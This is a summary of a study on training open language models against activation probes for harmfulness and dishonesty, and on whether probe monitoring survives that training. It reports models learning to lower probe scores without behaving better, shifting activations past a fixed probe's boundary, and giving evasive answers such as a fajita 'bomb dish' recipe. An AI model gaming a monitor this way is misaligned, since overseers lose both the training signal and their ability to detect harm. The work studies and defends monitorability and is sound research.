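Some developers would like to use a probe's score to train the model as well as to monitor it. But the model could learn to keep the score low without behaving any better, and the developers would then lose both the training signal and the monitor.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tests this on three open models. For harmfulness, the researchers used Mistral 7B, which has little safety training, and a version of Llama 3 8B with its tendency to refuse removed. For honesty, they used Qwen3 14B. At each step, the model wrote some answers, the probe scored the activations, and training adjusted the model to lower the scores. A penalty kept the model's behaviour on ordinary requests close to the original.

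When the probe stayed fixed, the objection was correct. Training lowered the scores to their target, but the average harmfulness of the answers never dropped below 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. The activations for harmful and harmless answers had moved together across the probe's boundary. For a detector with an SNR of 4, lowering every score by four standard deviations cuts the detection rate at the old threshold from 95% to 1%.

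The results were much better when the researchers updated the probe after each step, using the same labelled texts but new activations, and the answers became far less harmful. On MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, Qwen3's honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe and to 0.75 with several. In the harmfulness experiments, the updated probes turned by up to about 90° from their original directions. Such a large turn clearly shows that the representation changes during training, although an ordinary angle can exaggerate the practical difference between two templates.

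To find out whether detection survives, the researchers fitted new linear probes to the trained models. The AUROCs on held-out examples were:

| | Before training | Trained against one linear probe | Trained against a set of nonlinear probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, harmfulness | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3 8B, harmfulness | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3 14B, dishonesty | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

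The signal was therefore still almost intact. It also remained in the activations after training against fixed probes, so the probes failed there because their template was out of date.

The harmfulness probes were not very good to begin with. If the scores are Gaussian, AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90 correspond to detection rates of only 20–30% at a 1% false-alarm rate. The main test also used answers from an existing dataset, not answers written by the trained models. It shows that the models still represent harm in text they are given, but it is weaker evidence that a probe would catch the harmful answers they still produce.

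When asked how to make a bomb, the trained Llama model gave a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas. The selected models often produced such evasions or garbled text, and outright refusals made up at most 1% of their answers. When a new probe was applied to a similar harmless recipe, its scores were highest on the word "bomb". The researchers take this as a sign that the harmful concept remains detectable. But a monitor that relied on the highest-scoring token could raise a false alarm on the same recipe.

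The training was also brief, at 50 steps for harmfulness and 30 for honesty, and it updated only a limited set of weights added to the models. The researchers leave open whether detection would survive stronger optimisation. In one variant, they replaced the probe with a newly fitted one after every step, and harmfulness became harder to detect in some later layers.
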